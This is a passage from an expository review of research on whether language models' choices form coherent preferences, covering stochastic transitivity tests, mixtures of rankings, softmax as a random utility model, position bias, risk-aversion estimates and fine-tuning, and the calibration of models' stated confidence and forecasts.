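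These results don't show that the base models had better preferences. Only 12% of the possible combinations of choice probabilities for five options satisfy the weak condition, and 5% satisfy the mixture condition, so arbitrary probabilities would rarely pass. But a program that flips a coin passes both, as an earlier section explained, and so does one that always picks the first option, because Song and colleagues combined the two orders in which each pair was presented. The models also had to answer with a single token, so the small base models were likely to answer almost at random.

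### A stricter test of one noisy ranking

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a chooser must meet a tighter condition, called strong stochastic transitivity. If $p_{ij}$ and $p_{jk}$ are both at least one half, then

$$p_{ik}\ge\max(p_{ij},\,p_{jk})$$

The gap between $i$ and $k$ is at least as large as either of the smaller gaps, so the preference should be at least as clear. In the earlier example, the model picked A over B 75% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, so it should pick A over C at least 75% of the time. If it picked A over C only 65% of the time, its majority choices would not form a cycle, but the rate would be ten percentage points below the minimum the strong condition requires.

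In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young applied this condition to seven open models on four tasks. The models had to choose which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a driverless car should sacrifice, which of two US cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. None of the tasks involved gambles, so the only variation was in the answers. Each task had 50 items, which gave 1,225 pairs. The researchers presented each pair in four wordings and both orders, several times each, and labelled the options with randomly chosen letters.

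Chawla and colleagues sorted the items by how often each one won, took every group of three in that order, and calculated the average shortfall:

$$D=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(i,j,k)\in T}\max\big(\max(p_{ij},p_{jk})-p_{ik},\,0\big)$$

where $T$ is the set of 19,600 triples.

Sampling noise creates some shortfall even if a model has a single ranking. To estimate how much to expect, they fitted a curve that converts the difference between two items' average win rates into a choice probability. The curve could have any shape that never fell and gave 50% for a difference of zero. They used it to simulate 1,000 sets of answers, with as many answers per pair as in the real data, and counted how often the simulated shortfall was at least as large as the real one.

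In nearly all cases, the observed shortfall was too large for one noisy ranking to explain. Testing each of the eight combinations of wording and order separately gave the same result. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

The size of the failure varied greatly across these separate tests. The typical excess over the simulated shortfall was 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations and 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the driverless-car dilemmas. Both results were statistically significant, but the Qwen excess is too small to matter to anyone using the model.

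The control for labels is weaker than the controls for order and wording. In the printed procedure, the program draws two letters for each pair and keeps them for every wording, order and repetition. If a model tends to choose some letters over others, it will favour the same item every time that pair comes up, and this would look like a real preference instead of noise. Chawla and colleagues did not repeat the test with the labels held fixed.

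They also state that every random utility model, including Thurstone's, satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. That is true if every option is equally noisy, but Mazeika and colleagues fitted a version that lets the noise differ between options. The example with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 5 has a single ranking but misses the strong condition by 38 points. The test result is therefore evidence against a single ranking with equal noise, but it does not rule out a single ranking in which some options are much noisier than others.

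### Several rankings in one model

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model behaves as if it held several rankings and switched between them from answer to answer. Such a mixture can produce cycles even if every ranking is transitive. Suppose a model uses three rankings equally often, which from best to worst are A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so the model makes each of these choices two thirds of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox in voting in the eighteenth century.

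Their formula gives ranking $k$ a weight $\pi_k$, a set of Bradley-Terry scores $\theta_{ik}$ and a chance $\alpha_k$ that the model tosses a coin instead of following the ranking:

$$P_{ij}=\sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2}+(1-\alpha_k)\frac{e^{\theta_{ik}}}{e^{\theta_{ik}}+e^{\theta_{jk}}}\right]$$

They allowed up to five rankings and summarized the weights as an effective number:

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k\pi_k\ln\pi_k\Big)$$

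Two equal weights give an effective number of 2, while weights of 90% and 10% give 1.4. Human answers to the driverless-car dilemmas had weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, which give 2.57. The table lists the effective number for each model, with an asterisk where the fitting procedure failed its own checks.

| Model | Driverless car | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
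| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

On moral questions, several rankings could reflect competing values. Most of the human answers followed a ranking that resembled Gemma 4's, which protected children and pregnant women. A smaller share followed one that protected doctors, executives and people who obeyed the crossing signal. On factual questions, the extra rankings are mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 put Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in the one with the most weight. Mazeika and colleagues' formula could represent this as one ranking with an unusually large variance for Denver.

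Held-out prediction gives the best support for the mixture. Chawla and colleagues removed all the answers for a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. In most cases, the mixture did at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry ranking. The gains were largest on half-lives and the driverless car, and small or absent on jokes and city populations. Letter preferences are unlikely to explain the gains, because a random letter assigned to one pair carries no information about another. Chawla and colleagues did not compare the mixture with a single ranking that has unequal noise.

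The highest effective numbers are close to the limit of five, and in simulations the method recovered up to four rankings well but became less accurate with five. Chawla and colleagues also fitted the mixture to answers pooled over wordings and orders, so a model that followed one ranking when told to act as a comedian and another without that instruction would appear to have two. Even perfect data could not distinguish a model that chooses at random from one that follows one ranking half the time and its exact reverse the other half, because both would split every pair evenly.

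In eight of the table's 28 cases, the effective number is 1.00, yet the simulations still showed more shortfall than one ranking should produce. For OLMo 3 on half-lives, the excess was nearly eight percentage points. Something other than multiple rankings must cause the failures in these cases, possibly unequal noise or letter preferences.

### Why one ranking can predict well and still fail

The findings of Mazeika and colleagues and of Chawla and colleagues are compatible, though they seem to conflict. Suppose a model picks A over B 95% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 85%. The ranking A-B-C predicts the more common answer for every pair, so its accuracy is perfect by Mazeika and colleagues' measure. But strong stochastic transitivity requires a rate of at least 95% for A over C, and Bradley-Terry scores fitted to the other two pairs would predict 99.4%. With enough answers, a statistical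 test will reject the ranking as a full account of the choices.

The studies also differed in their materials and models. Many pairs drawn from kayaks, carbon taxes and asteroid strikes have an obvious winner, while many pairs drawn from 50 jokes are close. Mazeika and colleagues found the fewest cycles in the largest models they tested, such as GPT-4o, whereas the models in the later study had 35 billion parameters or fewer. A single ranking is a good guide to which of two options a capable model will usually choose, but a poor guide to how often it will choose that option, particularly when the two are close.

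### Changing outcomes by degree

A ranking of fixed outcomes doesn't show whether preferences extend sensibly to new ones. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and made each better or worse in steps. A model that prefers outcome A to outcome B should still prefer A when A improves. None of the questions involved uncertain outcomes.

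They had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each outcome, changing a single property. The instructions gave the example of going from a poor-quality generator to an excellent one. GPT-5.5 then checked the order of the steps, and 100 of 146 ladders survived. The models compared every step with 30 fixed statements, ten times in each order at temperature 0. This gave seven win rates for each ladder and statement, and a model passed if they never fell:

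$$p_1\le p_2\le\dots\le p_7$$

When models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they agreed with the intended order 97.3% of the time on average, but they passed the seven-step test only 59.5% of the time. A model might prefer step 5 to step 4 when comparing them directly, yet choose step 4 more often than step 5 when each is paired with the same outside statement. A single ranking with equal noise rules this out, for the same reason that it implies strong stochastic transitivity.

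| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than scale. Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models, but it made little difference to two other models and lowered GLM-4.5's score. The evidence against an effect of scale comes mainly from GPT-5.4 Mini beating the larger GPT-5.4, a single comparison within one model family.

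Random choices would pass about 0.2% of the time, so all the models were far from random. But a high pass rate doesn't necessarily show that a model responded to the steps. A program that always picked the first option would also pass, because each step would win exactly half its comparisons and a flat line counts as a pass. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, but its choices showed a statistically significant upward trend in only 58% of the pairings between a ladder and a statement, the smallest share of any model. Part of its success may therefore come from choices that did not respond to the steps. A drop of one win, from ten out of 20 to nine, is also enough to fail.

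Most failures were small departures from a rising trend. Ajayi and colleagues fitted a simple model that predicted choices from the step and the comparison statement, and tested it on held-out pairs. Given one trial in which a language model chose the ladder outcome and one in which it did not, the fitted model assigned a higher probability of that choice to the first trial 91.8% of the time. When they shuffled the steps, this fell to 66.4%. As with a single ranking, the step predicts a language model's choices well even though those choices often don't follow the exact order.

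### Rankings of moral wrongs

Wasson and colleagues had five models decide which of two moral violations was worse, again with no uncertain outcomes. The violations covered seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty and avoiding physical harm, at six levels of severity. Each model judged each severity level with the options in both orders, which made 60 sets of choices. A single ranking fitted 36 sets if the models had to follow it at least half the time, but only eight if they had to follow it 90% of the time. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or which choices went against it, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity level.

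Only 13 of the 60 sets fitted a mixture of rankings, however many rankings were allowed. Chawla and colleagues' formula is a special case of such a mixture, so it cannot fully account for the other 47. But the test does not allow for small errors, and the two studies used different models and questions.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over severity and order, four of the five models passed both the weaker single-ranking test and the mixture test. All four now ranked physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. Averaging can turn failures on the mixture test into a pass, but if every set passes, the average must pass too, because an average of mixtures of rankings is itself a mixture.

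## Reading choice probabilities from inside the model

Ten runs of the same question give only a rough estimate of a model's choice probability. Researchers who run an open model on their own computers can calculate the exact probabilities of "A" and "B" from one pass through the network, because it computes their scores before the software draws a token. Song and colleagues sampled one-token answers from ten Llama models, but could have read the same probabilities directly.

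Buchanan and Foster based a study on choice probabilities read from inside the model. They treat the scores as the values that a model gives to its options, arguing that softmax is a random utility model in another form.

### Softmax as a random utility model

To write softmax as a random utility model, let each option's fixed value be its score $s_i$, and let the temperature $T$ set the size of the noise:

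$$U_i = s_i + T\varepsilon_i$$

Suppose the noise terms are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the chance of a value below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x})$. Option $i$ wins if, for every rival $j$,

$$\varepsilon_j < \varepsilon_i + \frac{s_i-s_j}{T}$$

If $\varepsilon_i$ happens to equal $z$, the chance that rival $j$ falls short is $\exp(-e^{-z}e^{(s_j-s_i)/T})$. The chance that all the rivals fall short is the product of these terms, and multiplying them adds their exponents. The next step is to average over $z$, whose density is $e^{-z}\exp(-e^{-z})$. The second factor has the same form as the term for a rival with an equal score, so it supplies the missing term for option $i$ itself:

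$$P(i)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-z}\exp(-Ke^{-z})\,dz,\qquad K=\sum_j e^{(s_j-s_i)/T}$$

Substituting $t=e^{-z}$ turns this into a simple integral, and the result is softmax:

$$P(i)=\int_0^\infty e^{-Kt}\,dt=\frac{1}{K}=\frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

With scores of 2 and 1 at temperature 1, $K$ is $1+e^{-1}$, or about 1.37, which gives the same 73% as the table in the first section.

When economists apply this model to people, they have to assume the shape of the noise and infer the values from choices. With an open language model, they can read the scores directly, and the way the software draws tokens determines the shape of the noise. Programmers can draw tokens this way by adding Gumbel noise to the log-probabilities and choosing the token with the highest total, as *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) describes.

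The equivalence holds for any scores, so it is not evidence that a model has preferences. A program that always answers "A" also fits a random utility model, one that assigns the highest utility to the letter A. Buchanan and Foster must therefore also assume that the score for a label reflects the value of the option behind it, on the same scale in every prompt. They devised six diagnostics to test this assumption.

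### Twelve models and six diagnostics

The study tested seven open and five closed models, none in a reasoning mode. The models chose between investment portfolios described by an expected return, from 2% to 18%, and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the return may vary), from 10% to 55%. The prompt ended with "I choose Option", and the model completed it with one token at temperature 1. The choice probabilities show how much the model's answer would vary between runs, which is separate from the uncertainty in the portfolios' returns.

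The last column of the table gives the score of a chooser that assigns equal probability to each option, whether there are two or three.

| Diagnostic | What it requires | Range across models | Even chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The answer is one of the labels offered | 0.758–1.000 | 1 |
| Reflexivity | Identical portfolios get equal probabilities | 0.000–0.836 | 1 |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with a higher return and lower risk is more likely to be chosen | 1.000 | 0 |
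| Transitivity | Choices from separate pairs form no cycle | 0.857–1.000 | No score |
| Continuity | Preference changes sides as a portfolio gradually improves | 1.000 | No score |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | A clearly worse third portfolio leaves the odds between the first two unchanged | 0.122–0.920 | 1 |

All twelve models respected dominance. In every pair tested, they favored the portfolio with the higher return and lower risk. Buchanan and Foster checked 1,260 pairs separately for the open models, and the better portfolio had the higher score in both orders in all of them.

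Transitivity was also high. The diagnostic counts a set of three portfolios only if the first two choices form a chain, such as A over B and B over C, and then checks whether the model prefers A to C. Random choices would therefore score 0.5, rather than the 0.75 they would score if every set of three counted. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857, and the other models scored at least 0.957.

The perfect continuity scores mean much less. The test takes three portfolios that the model ranks in the order a, b, c. It changes c into a in steps and compares the portfolio at each step with b. A model passes if it prefers b at least once and the changing portfolio at least once. With eight steps, a model that chose by coin toss would pass more than 99% of the time.

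The reflexivity index for two identical portfolios is

$$R=1-\frac{|P(A)-P(B)|}{P(A)+P(B)}$$

Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1, which means that they gave one label more than 95% of the probability on average.

For independence of irrelevant alternatives, let $D$ be the change in the logarithm of the odds between the first two portfolios when the third appears. The index is

$$I=\frac{2}{1+e^{|D|}}$$

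If a model prefers A to B by 4 to 1 and adding C changes this to 12 to 1, the odds have tripled, so the index is 0.5, even though the model still prefers A. The lowest average index, 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B, corresponds to a roughly fifteenfold change in the odds. The highest, 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B, corresponds to a change of about 17%.

### Correcting for position

Most of these diagnostics would be hard to interpret if the label alone could decide the choice. Buchanan and Foster therefore presented each pair in both orders and took half the difference between the score gaps:

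$$\Delta z=\tfrac12\left(\Delta u-\Delta u^{\text{mirror}}\right)$$

Here $\Delta u$ is the score for A minus the score for B in the first order, and $\Delta u^{\text{mirror}}$ is the same difference after the portfolios swap labels.

Suppose the gap is 3 when portfolio P is option A, and 1 when portfolio Q is option A. The preference for P is half the difference, (3 − 1)/2 = 1. The bonus for being option A is half the sum, (3 + 1)/2 = 2. Without the bonus, the model would pick P 73% of the time. With it, the model picks P 95% of the time when P comes first and 27% when P comes second. Someone who asks only once will get one of those two probabilities instead of the corrected 73%.

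Averaging the two choice rates gives 61%, which understates the preference. *OSCAR* (2026), a study of models that judge other models' answers, derives the size of this effect. Near a tie, a position bonus of 2 would cut the average's response to quality differences to 42% of its true strength.

Half the difference is exact only if the bonus for a position is the same whichever option occupies it. The *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026), which extends the correction to longer lists, states this assumption. Any two readings can be split into a preference and a bonus, so the readings from one pair cannot show whether the assumption holds.

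The size of the bonus varies between pairs. Qwen 3 8B favored the first option by 0.30 on the pairs chosen for the main estimates, but favored the second by 0.99 on randomly chosen pairs. The correction allows for this variation because it only needs the bonus to be the same in both orders of a given pair.

### Estimates of risk aversion

To measure attitudes to risk, Buchanan and Foster fitted a simple formula to the choices. A portfolio with expected return $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, both in percent, has the value

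$$V=\mu-\beta(\sigma^2+\mu^2)$$

and the corrected score gap between two portfolios is $\kappa(V_A-V_B)$. A positive $\beta$ means risk aversion. The number $\kappa$ measures how strongly the scores respond to differences in value.

Every model had a positive $\beta$, from about 0.003 for the two Qwen models to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. Suppose a model must choose between a portfolio with a return of 7% and a standard deviation of 15% and one with a return of 12% and a standard deviation of 30%. At Qwen 3 8B's estimated $\beta$ of 0.0031, the safer portfolio is worth 6.2 and the riskier one 8.8. At Ministral's 0.0114, they are worth 3.9 and 0.1, so Ministral should choose the safer one. This caution may be specific to older models or to questions about investing, since Mikaelson and colleagues found newer models close to risk neutral on coin-toss gambles.

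For some models, the estimate depends heavily on wording. When the prompt gave the same figures in a compact list, the estimate for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015, which would switch its choice in the example from the safer portfolio to the riskier one. Ministral's fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043, while Gemma 4's stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 in all three wordings tested. The standard errors are tiny, but they measure how well the formula fits one wording, not how stable the preference is.

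Estimates of $\kappa$ ranged from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.482 for Gemma 4. After the position correction, if one portfolio is worth two points more than another, Gemma 4 should choose it 95% of the time and Llama 52%. Llama's scores barely change with the portfolios, which helps explain why it did best on both reflexivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives, since a model that chose each option with equal probability would get a perfect 1 on both.

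Large score gaps lower a model's independence index. If a third option changes the odds ninefold at temperature 1, the index is 0.2. The same scores would give a threefold change and an index of 0.5 at temperature 2. Among the seven open models, a higher $\kappa$ went with a lower index, with only one neighboring pair out of order. The index therefore shows that adding an option changes the odds, but it is a poor way to rank models by how consistent their preferences are.

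### Is position bias harmless?

Buchanan and Foster's appendix contradicts their claim that position bias has no economic consequence. They argue that the bias appears only when the portfolios are identical, so either choice gives the same result. But for the seven open models, the appendix reports how often position rather than content decided the choice, meaning that the model chose the same position in both orders.

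| Type of pair | Decided by position | Average strength of preference |
|---|---|---|
| One portfolio dominates | 0% | 6.1 |
| Higher return against lower risk | 14% | 4.2 |
| Equal value according to the fitted formula | 42% | 1.8 |

The size of the corrected score gap measures how strongly the model prefers one option. Position decides the choice whenever its bonus is larger than this gap, as in the example with a bonus of 2 and a preference of 1. The sampled gambles in an earlier section also showed order effects, but internal scores can be used to measure the bonus even when it is too small to change the choice.

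The middle row matters most in practice, because a client who delegates an investment decision is asking the model to weigh return against risk. The share of these choices decided by position ranged from 4% for Gemma 4 to 20% for Qwen 3 8B. If the models had valued both options in each of the last row's pairs exactly equally, position would have decided all of those choices. It decided only 42%, which suggests that the formula misses part of what drives the choices.

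A better argument that the bias is mostly harmless is that position matters most when two options are close in value, so choosing the slightly worse one loses little. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) makes a similar point about models that judge texts, where close pairs show the strongest position bias but affect the final ranking least. The size of the loss depends on the size of the bonus relative to $\kappa$. The average bonus is worth about 0.4 percentage points of expected return for Gemma 4, but about 3.6 points for Llama 3.1 70B, a difference few investors would consider small.

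### Training a model to have a chosen risk attitude

A client whose attitude to risk differs from the model's could try to change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further so that its internal numbers change. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B toward two values of $\beta$, 0.0001 (almost risk neutral) and 0.0045 (more cautious). For each training pair, they calculated the score gap that the chosen $\beta$ implies and trained the model to bring its own gap closer to that target. For the earlier pair of portfolios, the almost neutral target is a gap of 4.9 in favor of the riskier one when $\kappa$ is 1, so the model should choose the safer one less than 1% of the time.

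The paper then tested the two models on portfolios that were not in the training data. The estimates of $\beta$ were 0.000087 and 0.00456. The paper states that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but according to its own standard errors, each estimate is more than three standard errors from its target. These differences are too small to matter to an investor.

Matching the target risk attitude did not by itself fix the other faults. An earlier version of the almost neutral model matched its target $\beta$ but scored only 0.606 on reflexivity and 0.355 on independence of irrelevant alternatives. The final version scored 0.994 and 0.948. Its training added penalties for favoring a label and for changing the odds when a worse option appeared, but it also used more data and ran for longer, so the penalties may not explain all of the improvement. The cautious model scored 0.987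 and 0.800. Its independence score was lower than the original Llama's 0.920, but its $\kappa$ was 18 times as high, so it kept the odds fairly stable while responding far more to the portfolios.

The test portfolios were new, but the task had the same form as in training. Tang and Kejriwal's betting models lost accuracy when the form of the task changed. Until researchers test the fine-tuned models on other gambles, the results show only that training can set a risk attitude for this kind of portfolio question.

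### One-token answers and complete answers

The first token's probabilities can give the wrong answer if the model would normally start with something other than an option label. A chatbot might begin with "Sure" or refuse to answer, and the probabilities of A and B at that point may be a poor guide to its eventual choice. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token readings heavily misrepresented the written answers of models trained to follow instructions. The readings were also more sensitive to the prompt's format than the written answers were. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that the method suited older models, some of which could only assign probabilities to the options. Buchanan and Foster started the open models' answers with "I choose Option" to make a label the natural next token, but Llama 3.1 70B still often gave something else a higher probability.

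An exact reading also describes only the choice a model makes without reasoning. When Buchanan and Foster asked four small open models to explain before choosing, the position bonus grew in all four, even after allowing for the rise in $\kappa$. For Gemma 2 9B, the bonus rose from the equivalent of 2.9 percentage points of return to 8.2. When a model explains first, the label's probability depends on the explanation it happened to write, so one reading no longer gives the model's overall choice probability.

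Models trained to reason may behave quite differently. Reasoning made all three GPT-5.4 models more consistent in Ajayi and colleagues' test, so one-token readings could underestimate how consistent a model is when it reasons before answering.

In *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, Sun and Zhang (2025) extend the method to written answers. They let the model write freely, find the first token that settles the choice, and record the probabilities of all the options at that point. They prove that, at temperature 1, the average of these probabilities over many runs equals the model's choice probability. This is because each run gives the probability of a choice given the text so far, and averaging over the texts gives the overall probability.

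They tested this by having GPT-4o choose between two brands of diapers, or neither, at 16 prices, with 1,000 runs at each price. The outcomes involved no uncertainty. Estimating how strongly the choices responded to price, to within 5% with 95% confidence, took 16 runs per price with the internal probabilities and 383 with the choices alone. With GPT-5.2, using the internal probabilities reduced the number of runs needed only about sixfold. When they asked GPT-4o to state its choice probabilities, its answers differed markedly from its actual choices.

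Researchers can read a closed model's choice probabilities only if the company provides them. Buchanan and Foster sampled the OpenAI and Anthropic models 20 to 50 times per question because, they said, neither company does. That is wrong for OpenAI, since Sun and Zhang obtained the probabilities for GPT-4o, and Wasson and colleagues obtained them for GPT-5.2 with reasoning off. Sampling lowers some of the scores. A model that split its choices evenly between identical portfolios would average about 0.82 instead of 1 on reflexivity after 20 runs. This effect is far too small to explain the OpenAI and Anthropic models' scores, which were all below 0.08.

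Wasson and colleagues used token probabilities to study the moral choices of five models. They excluded Claude because Anthropic doesn't provide these probabilities. The readings had no sampling error, so a change after reversing the options could not be due to random sampling. In one set of choices by Grok, physical harm went from the worst of seven violations to the second least bad when the order changed.

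When a model reasons at length before choosing, its internal probabilities save researchers little work, even if the company provides them. The reasoning usually determines the choice before the model reaches the token that states it, so that token's probability is close to 0% or 100% in each run. Choices vary between runs because the reasoning text differs, and researchers still have to sample many of these texts to measure that variation.

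## Calibration of stated confidence

In the experiments with gambles, the model was usually given the odds. In most real decisions it has to estimate them, either the odds of a future event or the odds that its own answer is right. A future event is itself uncertain, but a factual question already has a right answer, so the only uncertainty is whether the model's answer matches it. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often statements turn out true, and it applies to both kinds of estimate.

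### Scoring ten forecasts

| Stated chance | Came true | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| 90% | No | 0.81 |
| 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| 70% | No | 0.49 |
| 20% | Yes | 0.64 |
| 20% | No | 0.04 |
| 20% | No | 0.04 |
| 20% | No | 0.04 |

Expected calibration error sorts forecasts into groups by stated chance and compares each group's average with how often its forecasts came true:

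$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,|\bar p_b-\bar y_b|$$

Here $n_b$ of the $N$ forecasts are in group $b$, $\bar p_b$ is their average stated chance and $\bar y_b$ is the share of them that came true. The 90% forecasts came true 75% of the time, the 70% forecasts 50% and the 20% forecasts 25%, so the error is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.12.

Ten forecasts are too few to show that this forecaster is miscalibrated. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who stated the same ten chances would have an average error of about 0.18, because outcomes in small groups of forecasts rarely match the stated chances exactly.

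The Brier score is the average squared error, which is 0.218 here. Lower is better. If the true chance is $p$ and the forecaster states $q$, the expected score is

$$p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$$

This is lowest when $q=p$, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe.

Calibration error gives no such incentive. Half of the ten forecasts came true, so someone who said 50% every time would have a calibration error of 0. They would look better than the forecaster in the table, even though they never distinguished likely events from unlikely ones. The Brier score ranks the two correctly, because always saying 50% scores 0.25, which is worse than the forecaster's score.

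Researchers measure discrimination, the ability to tell cases apart, with a statistic called AUROC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen forecast that came true had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen one that did not, with ties counting as half. The forecaster in the table scores 0.74, and one who always says 50% scores 0.5.

A decomposition named after the meteorologist Allan Murphy splits the Brier score into three parts:

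$$0.218=0.018-0.050+0.250$$

The first part is miscalibration, the average squared gap between stated and observed rates. The second is resolution, which measures how far the groups' observed rates differ from the overall rate, or base rate. The third is the score for always stating the base rate. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) uses the base rate as its reference for 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket.

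### Three ways to obtain a model's confidence

The simplest way to get a model's confidence in an answer is to ask for a number. This works with any model and takes one run, but the number is also generated text, so it may reflect a habitual response rather than the model's uncertainty.

Researchers can also measure confidence from token probabilities, if the company that runs the model provides them. One method uses the probability of the option the model chose. The other, called P(True), shows the model its answer in a new conversation, asks whether the answer is correct and uses the probability of "yes".

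The third way is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Agreement estimates the model's choice probability, not its chance of being right. A model that names Sydney as Australia's capital in 19 of 20 runs has 95% agreement on a wrong answer. Agreement also rises as the temperature falls, whatever the model knows. Counting only exact matches can make agreement look too low. In the Feynman test from the first section, "Queens" and "New York City" would count as different answers, although Queens is part of New York City.

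### What training after pretraining does

After pretraining, developers train a model on example answers and then on people's preferences between answers. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compared these later stages in four families of small open models. During preference training, the average probability of the chosen option rose by 9.3 percentage points relative to accuracy, which hardly changed. The probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before. Preference training had mainly widened the gaps between the options' scores, and dividing the scores by a suitable temperature removed almost all of the added calibration error.

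Wider gaps should also make samples agree more often, just as a lower temperature does, without adding any information to the model.

Stated confidence may be better or worse calibrated than token probabilities. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Katherine Tian and colleagues that asking such trained models for a number could give better calibration. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on exam questions in African languages and found a higher calibration error for stated confidence (0.561) than for token probabilities (0.429). In English the two were about equal.

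Reasoning models tend to state high confidence whether or not they are right. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, asked three small models mathematics questions ten times each. The models stated a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of their answers. The researchers then trained one of the models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, minus the squared error of its stated confidence. Calibration error fell, but discrimination did not improve. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder test than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

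This happened because such training can reinforce only the confidence levels a model states, and this model rarely stated low ones. When Wang, Luo and colleagues first trained the model on examples covering the whole range of confidence, the same rewards improved both calibration and discrimination.

### Current models on questions with known answers

Models state sensible probabilities when the evidence determines the correct one. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) gave nine models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a choice between two equally likely diagnoses. Each symptom or colleague's opinion was right two times in three, so one piece of evidence implies a 67% chance that the diagnosis it supports is correct, two that agree imply 80%, and three imply 89%. The models' average stated confidence was 66%, 77% and 86%. Averages can hide individual models' errors,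 but these models were clearly using the evidence.

Models find it harder to judge their own knowledge. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models three times each, at temperature 1, on 200 unpublished questions with four options each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, mathematics, exact words from books and facts that the models could not know. Guessing at random with 25% stated confidence gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875, and five models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, with 0.367.

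ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but it also rewards accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, so always stating 82.7% would have scored 0.143. A human volunteer with internet access was right 70.5% of the time and scored 0.105, about half the 0.208 for always stating 70.5%. The two scores are almost equal, but the volunteer's confidence added much more information to the accuracy rate.

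Calibration errors are much larger on very hard questions. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, and found calibration errors from 0.47 to 0.85. Gemini 3 Flash stated an average confidence of 89% and had a calibration error of 0.50. A model's calibration on one set of questions may therefore not carry over to harder ones.

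### Forecasts of future events

A model cannot have memorised events that happened after its training data ended. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight models on 287 questions as they stood on July 1, 2026, and let them search for material published before that date. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were almost equally accurate, with Brier scores of 0.173 and 0.181, but their calibration errors were 0.058 and 0.110. With this many questions spread evenly over ten groups, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an average calibration error of about 0.06 by chance. GPT-6 Astra's error is therefore no larger than chance would produce, while Claude Opus 5.5's probably is. Each model gave one forecast per question in each setting, so the study does not measure how much forecasts vary between runs.

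On the 54 questions that matched a Polymarket contract, the leading models were about as accurate as the market price. However, in *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) found that the market was clearly more accurate. They saved search results every two days while 150 questions were open, and later gave each model the same results. On the last forecast before each event, the market's Brier score was 0.176, and the four main models scored between 0.217 and 0.244.

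In a Murphy decomposition, the models' average forecast was as well calibrated as the market's but had only about half the resolution. Claude Sonnet 5 was also overconfident at low probabilities. Events it forecast at about 5% happened 38% of the time. Tao and colleagues attribute the largest gaps mainly to facts missing from the search results. This may help explain the disagreement with the other study, where the models chose their own searches.

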